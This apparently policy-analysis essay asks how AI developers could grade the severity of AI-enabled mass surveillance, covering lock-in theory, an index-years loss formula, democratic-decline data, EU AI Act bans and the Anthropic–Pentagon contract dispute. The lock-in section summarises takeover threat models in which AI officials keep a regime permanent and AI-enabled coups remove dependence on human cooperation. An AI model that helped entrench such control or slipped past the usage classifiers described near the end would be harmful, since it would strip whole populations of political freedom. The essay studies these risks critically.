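The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived may limit their desires to what seems possible, and so report more satisfaction than their circumstances justify. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who had learned not to expect equal rights. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. They are a serious problem for any scale based on surveys, because the more surveillance reduced people's desire for freedom, the less harm the surveys would show.

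The low Chinese price fits this account. In the 2026 experiment, people's country of residence accounted for 54 per cent of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, but only 28 per cent in how much they valued income and 30 per cent in how much they valued safety. People who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy also valued elections less, and an authoritarian government has good reason to encourage that belief.

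Other findings fit it less well. India holds national elections, yet respondents in its cities put a lower price on them than respondents in any other country except China and Singapore. Alsan and colleagues found that people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to sacrifice rights than their more advantaged compatriots in every country they studied. If deprivation generally taught people to want less freedom, they would be more willing to do so. Chinese respondents may also have been guarded in their answers. Adserà and colleagues say they did not design their experiment to find out where such values come from.

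A developer could avoid the problem by using one price for everyone, taken from people who have lived with free elections. The Mexican price would make the loss of elections in China more than three times as severe as Chinese respondents rated it. Using one price treats everybody's freedom as equally valuable, but it overrules the people concerned because it assumes they would answer differently if they were free.

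Sen and Nussbaum prefer to judge a society by what its members are able to do rather than by how satisfied they are. For surveillance, that would mean counting the people who cannot safely criticise their government, including those who say they don't mind. People getting used to surveillance would no longer distort the count, but someone would still have to decide how many people must lack this freedom for the harm to be as bad as one death.

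### Whether liberty has a price at all

The American philosopher John Rawls would have rejected putting any price on freedom. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that once a society is prosperous enough for people to make real use of basic liberties such as the vote and political speech, it may restrict them only for the sake of liberty itself, never for economic gain. On this view, we can't judge what elections are worth from the income at which an average Mexican would give them up, any more than we can judge how wrong slavery is from the price at which a desperate person would sell himself into it.

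Alsan and colleagues remark that many people consider civil liberties "sacred" and "nontradable", but the researchers found that many were clearly willing to trade them for better public health. Rawls's defenders can answer that what people will accept under threat doesn't settle what anyone may take from them. People also have no right to give up other people's liberties. In the 2023 experiment, when two societies were identical except that one was a democracy, about three-quarters of respondents preferred the democracy, and the remaining quarter had no right to give up the votes of the rest.

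Under Rawls's priority of liberty, a severity scale would rank the end of basic liberties above any financial loss. The rule doesn't determine whether a dictatorship is worse than a pandemic, because Rawls counted the integrity of the person among the basic liberties, and both threaten what he wanted to protect. A developer with one team to test for both dangers still compares them when it divides the team's time, even if it never writes down an exchange rate.

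The survey prices are too unstable to set a threshold, and the rates for converting them into deaths are even less stable. The prices are still evidence that the end of free elections should be given some weight. Even at the lowest price in the table, losing free elections is equivalent to every adult losing more than a quarter of the average income each year until elections return.

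## Grading surveillance by how long freedom is lost

The choice experiments put a price on one year without elections, so the total harm depends on how many years pass before elections return. At the Mexican price, the invented country of 20 million adults loses $900 billion if elections return after five years and $9 trillion if they return after fifty. Some writers think duration matters more than anything else in judging political harm. A country can recover from the disaster of a police state that falls within a decade, but they put a permanent one in the same class as human extinction.

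### Tyranny as a permanent loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom graded dangers this way long before AI developers wrote frontier frameworks. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rates a harm by how badly it affects each person and by its scope, which ranges from a single person to all later generations. A risk is existential if the harm is crushing and its scope includes all future generations. Extinction qualifies, and so does any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if billions of people survive.

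Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls the political version an unrecoverable dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020). His example is a world under one totalitarian government, where indoctrination, surveillance and enforcement leave people no realistic way out. Ord does not count a tyranny that is eventually overthrown as an existential catastrophe, however many people it harms. Surveillance therefore matters to his argument only as far as it helps make the tyranny permanent.

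Deaths matter little when harm is graded by how long freedom is lost. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) pointed out that about three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years under the Khmer Rouge, which killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian government. He still thought that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

Caplan, an economist, also tried to explain why totalitarianism had not lasted. While preparing the chapter, he wrote on the economics website Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was their short lives. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In the chapter, Caplan argued that totalitarianism had not lasted mainly because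 leaders die and less committed people succeed them, and because freer, richer countries undermine belief in the system. He discussed the telescreen in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, through which the police watch people at home. But he worried more about technologies that could keep leaders alive or identify loyal successors, and about a world government that would leave no free countries for comparison.

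In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered whether AI could solve the problem of succession. They assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. A government could store its goals in AI systems, keep many copies, and compare them to correct errors. AI officials would not grow old or lose faith in the cause. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they argued, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. Surveillance would help it find rebels, but most of its stability would come from the loyalty of the AI systems that did the surveillance and all its other work.

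*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might get that much control. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI that surpassed the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning could end that dependence. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. In the invented country, any of the 200,000 analysts could warn a friend or leak the list of targets. A government that used a model instead would not face that risk from analysts.

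These writers do not all mean the same thing by lock-in. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel's definition requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, run by AGI, whose values never change. A surveillance state in one country could meet the first definition, but it would have to take over the world to meet Riedel's.

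### A measure in index-years

An assessor can turn the argument about duration into a number by multiplying three quantities:

**loss = people affected × fall in a freedom index × expected years until freedom returns**

If a country that has lost political freedom has the same chance of regaining it every year, the expected number of years without it is 1 divided by that chance, which is called the reversal rate. The loss is measured in index-years, where one index-year is one person living for one year under a government that scores a full point lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

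If a country of 50 million people falls by 0.5 on such an index, it loses 25 million index-years each year. At a reversal rate of 3 per cent a year, the loss lasts about 33 years on average and totals about 833 million index-years. If surveillance halves the reversal rate, the total doubles, although the annual loss stays the same.

Economists usually give future harms less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, each year's harm counts for about 3 per cent less than the previous year's. Discounting has the same effect in the formula as a higher reversal rate, so the assessor divides 1 by the sum of the two rates. The figures in the table are illustrative.

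| Reversal rate per year | Expected years | Loss without discounting (million index-years) | Loss discounted at 3% (million index-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 833 | 417 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 1,667 | 556 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 5,000 | 714 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 25,000 | 806 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | 833 |

With discounting, halving a tyranny's yearly chance of ending from 3 to 1.5 per cent adds only a third to the loss. Even a tyranny that never ends is only twice as bad as one with a 3 per cent chance of ending each year. A developer that discounted at this rate would have little reason to give lock-in its own severity level.

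The case for discounting is weaker for freedom than for money. Governments discount future costs partly because they expect later generations to be richer and so to value an extra dollar less. But in the 2026 choice experiment, people offered high incomes cared about elections roughly as much as those offered low ones, so richer generations may value the vote just as much. Ord would not give a harm less weight merely because it happens later, but he would adjust for the chance that humanity does not survive until then. On his approach, the discount rate would be far below 3 per cent, and the table's third column would be much closer to the truth.

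The formula also has to compare a country's score with what it would have been without surveillance, because a government that already rules without free elections may use a model it has bought to stay in power without the score falling. Suppose 50 million people live under such a government at a score of 0.1, and each year they have a 3 per cent chance of rising to 0.6. If surveillance cuts that chance to 1.5 per cent, they wait an extra 33 years on average and lose 833 million index-years. An assessor who looked only for a fall in the index would record no loss, even though this equals the total loss for the free country in the first example.

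### What a point on the index means

The most obvious candidate for the index is the Liberal Democracy Index from the research institute V-Dem. It runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of speech, media and association. The liberal part covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and whether courts and parliament can restrain the government. V-Dem bases much of both parts on ratings by thousands of country experts and reports a confidence interval for each score.

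The fall of 0.5 in the example is larger than any now under way. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, and that Hungary had fallen furthest since its decline began. The table multiplies the fall in each of three countries by that country's approximate population.

| Country | Period | Fall in the index | People | Loss per year at the 2025 level (index-years) |
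|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 to 2025 | 0.451 | 9.5 million | 4 million |
| United States | 2023 to 2025 | 0.218 | 343 million | 75 million |
| India | 2008 to 2025 | 0.309 | 1.5 billion | 460 million |

India's yearly loss is more than a hundred times Hungary's, although its score fell by less. V-Dem also weights scores by population when it describes the experience of the average citizen. But a severity scale weighted by population would rarely place the end of democracy in a small country at a high level, so it would need a lower threshold for small countries or a separate rule for a country that loses its freedom completely.

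Equal falls in the index may also represent unequal losses of freedom. V-Dem's codebook gives the index as 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL, where E is the electoral score raised to the power of 1.585 and L is the liberal score. If a government weakens the courts and L drops by 0.2, the index falls by 0.13 where E is 0.8, but by 0.07 where E is 0.2. This difference may be justified if independent courts matter more in a country with fair elections, but someone who loses the protection of a judge in a near-dictatorship might not consider their loss smaller.

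The index is also an imperfect measure of what surveillance does. It has no item for monitoring itself, so a secret programme could cover a whole population without changing the score. It does include some of the consequences, such as media self-censorship, which had become worse in 26 of the 44 declining countries. The experts also learn of some changes late, and V-Dem reassesses election-specific indicators only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still relied on the quality of the 2024 elections.

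V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the scores for past years, so a developer would have to specify which edition it used. Otherwise, a harm could move up or down a severity level when nothing in the country had changed. The index is still useful for separating large losses from small ones, but a figure like 833 million is more precise than the index can justify.

### How long autocracies have lasted

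The 3 per cent reversal rate was an assumption. The standard data on how long autocracies last come from a 2014 dataset by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as a ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders, so one regime can outlast several rulers. About half of the regime changes they studied replaced one autocracy with another, so people can remain unfree long after the regime that took their freedom has fallen.

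In a 1999 study, Geddes found that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. Dividing 1 by these durations gives a yearly chance of collapse of roughly 11, 7 and 4 per cent. If half of the collapses in each group led to another autocracy, the reversal rates would be about 6, 3 and 2 per cent. Three per cent is a plausible middle value, but it is probably too high for the governments best able to run mass surveillance, which tend to have a strong party and a large bureaucracy. The averages also cover only regimes that had ended, so they leave out the Chinese Communist Party, which has now ruled for longer than the Soviet party did.

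*U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem Institute policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, covers 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy began to slide towards autocracy. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them. In 46 per cent of all the episodes, it broke down and then came back, with the slide usually halted and reversed within about five years of its start. Nord and Lindberg call reversal "close to impossible" once a slide has lasted more than a decade. No country had returned to its earlier level of democracy after that long, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

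If the reversal rate falls over time, a formula with a constant rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all countries that lose their freedom regain it after an average of five years, a rate of about 20 per cent a year, and the other half have a 1 per cent chance each year, which means an average of 100 years. The expected duration is then 52.5 years. An assessor who averaged the two rates first would get 10.5 per cent and a duration of less than ten years. Almost all of the expected loss comes from countries that miss the early chance to recover. A developer that waits for conclusive proof may therefore miss the years in which suspending a government's access to its model could still help.

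However, "close to impossible" is too strong for dictatorships in general. V-Dem counts a recovery as a U-turn only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline, so quick recoveries are partly built into the definition. The Gambia was one of Africa's few long-standing democracies until a coup in 1994, and it began returning to democracy with an election in 2016, 22 years later. Nord and colleagues list this as a separate episode of democratization, not a U-turn. Spain and Portugal also became democracies after decades of dictatorship. The ten-year finding is therefore stronger evidence that long, gradual declines are hard to undo than it is that old dictatorships cannot fall.

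The chance of recovery also varies from one period to another. In 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc, 73 countries were becoming more democratic. By 2012 the number had fallen to 18, and it was 18 again in 2025. A reversal rate based on the early 1990s would greatly overstate the chance of recovery now.

### Freedom that does not last

A country that regains its freedom may lose it again. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82 per cent of those that recovered kept their new level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have not. Only Mali and Malawi passed the five-year mark, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year.

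Bianchi and colleagues also object to V-Dem calling these recoveries "democratic", because 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended with a government that was not democratic. They say countries relapse because autocrats leave loyal judges and officials behind, and because new leaders often find their predecessors' powers useful. They do not discuss surveillance here, but a system for reading everyone's messages is the kind of power a new government might keep.

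Zambia fits their account. The opposition won the 2021 election and the country counted as a democracy again by 2022, but V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again in 2025, after the new government restricted rights and the media. Yet five years is a short time to judge whether a recovery will last. V-Dem's latest list of ten continuing U-turns also includes Brazil and Poland, where voters removed the government before democracy broke down.

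The formula can badly underestimate the loss when a country regains its freedom and then loses it again. Suppose each period without freedom lasts ten years on average and each period of freedom lasts five. Over a century, people in that country would be without freedom about two-thirds of the time. The formula would count only the first ten years, because it treats the first recovery as the end of the harm. An assessor could correct this by estimating the total number of years without freedom over a fixed period.

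### Whether any government could last for ever

No government in history has proved permanent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states. Anyone who claims that a future police state would be permanent has to explain why none of these would bring it down.

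The historical record can't rule out permanent government, because a permanent government would so far look the same as one that is merely old. But the record gives little support for permanence either. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting 77 years, the present age of Communist rule in China. With a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year, it would have a 93 per cent chance. China's case taken alone thus favours the lower rate by a little more than four to one. But this is weak evidence, because people choose China as an example for having survived, and among 280 regimes a few would probably last that long by luck.

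Of the three causes of collapse, surveillance mainly affects resistance. If each contributed one percentage point to a 3 per cent reversal rate, a government that made resistance impossible would still face a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year. It would last 50 years on average instead of 33. That is half as much harm again, but a long way from lock-in. To reach a rate of 0.1 per cent, the government would also have to be almost safe from invasion and from disputes over who rules next. (How much surveillance really reduces resistance is a separate question, which depends on studies of actual governments.)

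A ruler's death does not always end the regime. Many of the regimes in the dataset by Geddes and colleagues survived a change of leader, and North Korea has passed from father to son twice. But a regime often becomes more or less harsh under a new leader. Stalin's successors kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people, so an assessor who assumed that the Soviet Union was as bad in 1970 as in 1937 would overstate the total harm. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would reply that AI officials could keep a regime as harsh as its founder wanted. Their argument requires AI that can run a state by itself and keep its goals unchanged for ever, and a model that sorts messages for the secret police is not evidence of either ability.

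Rival countries are the strongest reason to doubt that a tyranny could become permanent. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much of his fear was about world government. Rivalry can also make surveillance worse, since governments that fear foreign spies have a reason to watch their own citizens. A tyranny with nuclear weapons may also be able to keep its neighbours out for a very long time without ruling any of them.

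In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". A developer could accept that AI may eventually make lock-in possible without treating each surveillance product as a step towards it.

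### Small chances of an endless loss

Duration creates a further difficulty when an assessor multiplies it by likelihood. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a tyranny that lasts a billion years and lowers the index by 0.5 for 8 billion people. The expected loss is 4 billion index-years, nearly five times the certain loss in the country of 50 million people. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet the choice between them would outweigh everything an assessor could measure.

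Small probabilities don't distort expected-cost calculations as long as the stakes are limited. Caplan gave an example on Econlib (2008) after reading the book containing his chapter. If 7 billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, the expected cost is $70 billion. A chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. The book as a whole had not frightened him, and nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

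Bostrom described the problem with unlimited stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger without a weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little the man believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A campaigner could put the same pressure on a developer by claiming that a dictatorship would last even longer. A developer could also use this reasoning to justify surveillance, because Bostrom has argued that constant monitoring of everyone might one day be necessary to stop small groups from destroying civilisation. If both sides can claim a tiny chance of preventing an endless loss, the calculation doesn't show which side is right.

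Defenders of the duration argument can reply that some of the probabilities are not tiny, since Caplan's 5 per cent is far higher than the chances people normally ignore. Defenders can also point out that biological risks raise the same difficulty, because a pandemic that ended humanity would be an endless loss too. This second reply is fair, so a developer that counts future generations for pandemics should also count them for tyranny. OpenAI's thresholds in deaths and dollars avoid the problem because they leave out future generations in both cases.

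The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory for handling such cases must accept at least one of three unattractive results. It may require giving up a sure benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may permit passing up any gain, however vast, to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

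The most practical solution for a severity scale is to stop counting after a fixed period. With a limit of 100 years and no discounting, the example with a 3 per cent reversal rate comes to about 790 million index-years, and a permanent loss to 2.5 billion. Permanence then makes the harm about three times as bad, which is enough to move it up a level without making every other harm trivial. V-Dem's data on reversals also go back roughly a century, so the assessor would not have to guess at unobserved rates.

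Bostrom and Ord would object that a limit of 100 years leaves out most of what makes lock-in terrible. A developer could partly address this objection by flagging any outcome likely to last longer than that and asking for a separate decision on it, instead of adding more years to the total. OpenAI's last criterion is similar because it depends on whether a harm can be remedied, not on how many years it will last.

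## Prohibiting uses of surveillance instead of grading the harm

Every scale described so far requires someone to estimate how bad surveillance will be before deciding what to do about it. Some campaigners, lawmakers and developers would skip the estimate and prohibit certain uses outright, much as international law bans torture regardless of how much a particular interrogation would hurt.

Supporters of prohibition object to grading mainly because it invites governments to trade liberty for other benefits. If a scale treats ten years without elections as equal to 5,000 deaths, a government that expects surveillance to prevent 6,000 deaths from terrorism can claim a net benefit. Rawls's priority of liberty rules out trading liberty for money, and a ban also rules out trading it for safety. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, wants enforceable limits on biometric mass surveillance,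 social scoring and predictive policing because they "reduce individuals to objects of control". On this view, the wrong does not depend on how many people suffer later.

Grading may also come too late if the assessor waits for evidence of lost freedom, whereas a regulator can enforce a ban before a system has harmed anyone.

A ban also stops uses that would do more good than harm, such as searching a city's cameras for an abducted child, so lawmakers usually write exceptions.

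### What the EU bans

The original list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Six of its eight items concern surveillance.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Covers only untargeted collection |
| Identifying people in public places from their faces or other biometric data, live, for law enforcement | Police may search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevent an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism; and look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
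| Inferring race, political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data | Does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Social scoring | Applies if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
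| Recognising emotions at work or in schools | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |

To use an exception for live identification, police need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Looser rules apply to searches of recorded footage.

The exceptions show that the EU did weigh rights against benefits. Lawmakers decided that scanning a crowd is justified to catch a kidnapper but not a pickpocket. But they decided this once, in public, before any police force had a particular suspect in mind.

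The list would do little to protect people in the invented country of 20 million adults. None of the six bans mentions reading private messages. Ranking people by their hostility to the government might count as social scoring if it led to punishment, but the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore run the whole programme without breaching Article 5.

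### Usage policies and red lines

AI developers also prohibit some surveillance uses in their usage policies, the terms that customers accept, and can change these policies at any time. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 closely repeated most of the EU's surveillance bans and applied them to customers everywhere. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbade customers to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Since 2024, Anthropic had been willing to make exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on domestic surveillance.

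The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and that people must never do with it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the campaign, which they launched at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. A few weeks before the deadline, no such agreement seemed close.

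The campaign includes a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring among its examples of red lines, though it does not endorse any specific one. It points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already adopted this ban. They did so in a non-binding 2021 recommendation. A government can easily accept a ban that it doesn't think applies to its own conduct, and the members include China, whose government had by then spent years monitoring Xinjiang.

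Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that large-scale surveillance with AI should be considered a crime against humanity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he named four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He thought democracies might need some of these for defence, but he drew absolute red lines against mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at their own people. In a passage quoted by Euronews (2026), he wrote that a powerful model could read billions of conversations and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming".

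Persecution is already a crime against humanity, but its definition probably doesn't cover a government that monitors everyone alike. Amodei's proposal would close that gap and give surveillance the same legal standing as extermination, without requiring any deaths. A court would still need to know which surveillance he meant, because he supports using AI for foreign intelligence, which can also involve collecting information on a very large scale.

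### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A month after the essay, Anthropic lost the US Department of Defense as a customer over one of Amodei's red lines. Its terms for the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this wording and the chronology from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept.

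Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. He said the last two threats contradicted each other because one implied that Anthropic's model Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

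OpenAI had meanwhile made its own deal, which allowed "all lawful purposes". Its main privacy clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department agreed on stricter wording, but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change on 3 March. The text OpenAI published bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through personal data bought from commercial suppliers. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

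Nobody in the dispute defended mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it was illegal and the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed about what "mass surveillance" covered and who would decide.

The word "lawful" mattered most because, as Amodei noted, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but a model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for millions of people. If this is legal, a contract that allows any lawful use permits it. Parnell's assurance covers this practice only if buying the data counts as surveillance.

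OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority for domestic mass surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* replied that American governments had spent decades stretching the law to cover sweeping programmes. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the laws as they stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen the limits, but this does not help where those laws were already loose. The March wording on purchased data is a better protection because it addresses that practice explicitly instead of leaving it to the general law.

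The word "domestic" excludes everyone abroad, so neither company's red line would stop American agencies from monitoring the invented country. OpenAI's contract may also leave out some people who live in the United States. In American surveillance law, a US person is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, which excludes foreign students and unauthorised immigrants.

OpenAI's new clause drops the word "mass", so on paper it protects even a single American. But it adds the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and an agency that monitors foreigners will also collect messages that Americans send them, which it could claim was unintentional. Anthropic's wording has no test of intent, but it doesn't specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". It might not stop a government from using a model to follow 200 protest organisers, like those whose arrest did so much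 damage in the invented country.

### The response of courts and Congress

Anthropic sued in two federal courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its legal powers, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Her order still leaves the government free to give the work to another company, CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

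On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law before Judge Lin concerned sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the judges as saying that the outcome depended on what Anthropic did, not on its reasons.

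This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a ban through the model itself. Training a model to refuse forbidden work is more reliable than trusting a customer's promise, but the majority treated that training as part of the risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither judgment settled whether mass surveillance with AI is lawful.

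Congress could settle it, but does not appear to have passed any such limit by the start of December. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on military AI in June. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI but found important gaps in them. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, which doesn't meet until January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats and their allies have signalled they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

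### What a ban leaves open

A ban still needs a threshold. The EU had to choose a four-year sentence as its cutoff, and Anthropic's contract needed a definition of "mass". These thresholds are easier to apply because they describe an act rather than its consequences. A regulator can find out how a company built a database of faces without predicting how the database will affect democracy. But choosing which acts to ban still requires a judgment about severity, since nobody proposes to ban every security camera.

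A usage ban also does not address the risk from a model that nobody has misused yet. Suppose a new model can link anonymous accounts to named people at a hundredth of the previous cost. A capability threshold for surveillance would require the developer to test for this ability and strengthen its security before release. If the developer had only a usage policy, it could release the model at once because its customers had agreed to follow the policy, but that agreement would not bind someone who stole a copy of the model.

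A developer's prohibition also doesn't bind a customer who goes elsewhere. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The department still had capable models after Anthropic refused, though the refusal may have improved the terms. Within a week of Amodei's statement, the department and OpenAI had agreed on a clause about purchased data, the practice Amodei had used as his example. An autocracy that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to agree to any terms.

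Defenders of bans can reply that it is easier to check whether someone has broken a rule than whether a political forecast is right. An assessor grading surveillance in the invented country has to estimate whether it cuts the government's yearly chance of losing office from 10 per cent to 2, and decades may pass before anyone knows if the estimate was right. By contrast, an auditor enforcing a ban on analysing purchased location records needs access to the system's logs.

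OpenAI says it can check that the Pentagon respects its red lines. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI controls the classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses, and its security-cleared staff are involved in the work. OpenAI can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaches it. These safeguards are stronger than a written promise alone, but a classifier that processes a request to summarise 10,000 messages may not be able to tell whose messages they are. Outsiders can't inspect classified work, and OpenAI would lose a large customer if it reported a violation. After the March changes, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, TechRadar reported.

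A ban's wording determines how much easier it is to verify. An auditor could check the logs for breaches of a rule such as "no bulk location records of people in the United States", but would need evidence of motive to verify compliance with a ban on intentional surveillance. Narrow rules are easier to get around, though, because an agency barred from analysing location records can buy browsing histories instead. A developer could keep adding rules as agencies found new sources of data, but it would still have to judge how bad each practice was to decide which rules were worth losing a customer over.

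## Whether surveillance silences dissent and keeps regimes in power

A developer needs to know how surveillance practices affect political life to judge which ones are worth losing a customer over. The figures for the invented country, where 20 million adults grew quieter and the government's yearly chance of losing office fell from 10 per cent to 2, were assumptions. Researchers looking for similar effects in real countries have had more success measuring what people stop reading and saying under surveillance than measuring whether it helps governments last longer.

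American judges have doubted that the chilling effect of surveillance counts as harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's collection of data on civilians because the plaintiffs had alleged only a "subjective" chill, not a specific, objective harm. In February 2013, the court relied on that ruling to dismiss a case against the National Security Agency (NSA), finding fears of future monitoring too speculative. Four months later, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's surveillance, which gave researchers an event they could study.

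### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Snowden had leaked. They revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data from internet companies. The NSA had already been running it for years, but many more people learned about it that month. Any sudden change in their behaviour would therefore come from the belief that someone might be watching.

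In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for such a change on Wikipedia. He matched 48 terrorism-related articles to a list of keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then tested for a sudden drop and a change of direction. He did the same for other groups of articles that were less likely to worry readers.

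| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | Over 30% | Still rising |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% | From rising to falling |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | 26% | From rising to falling |
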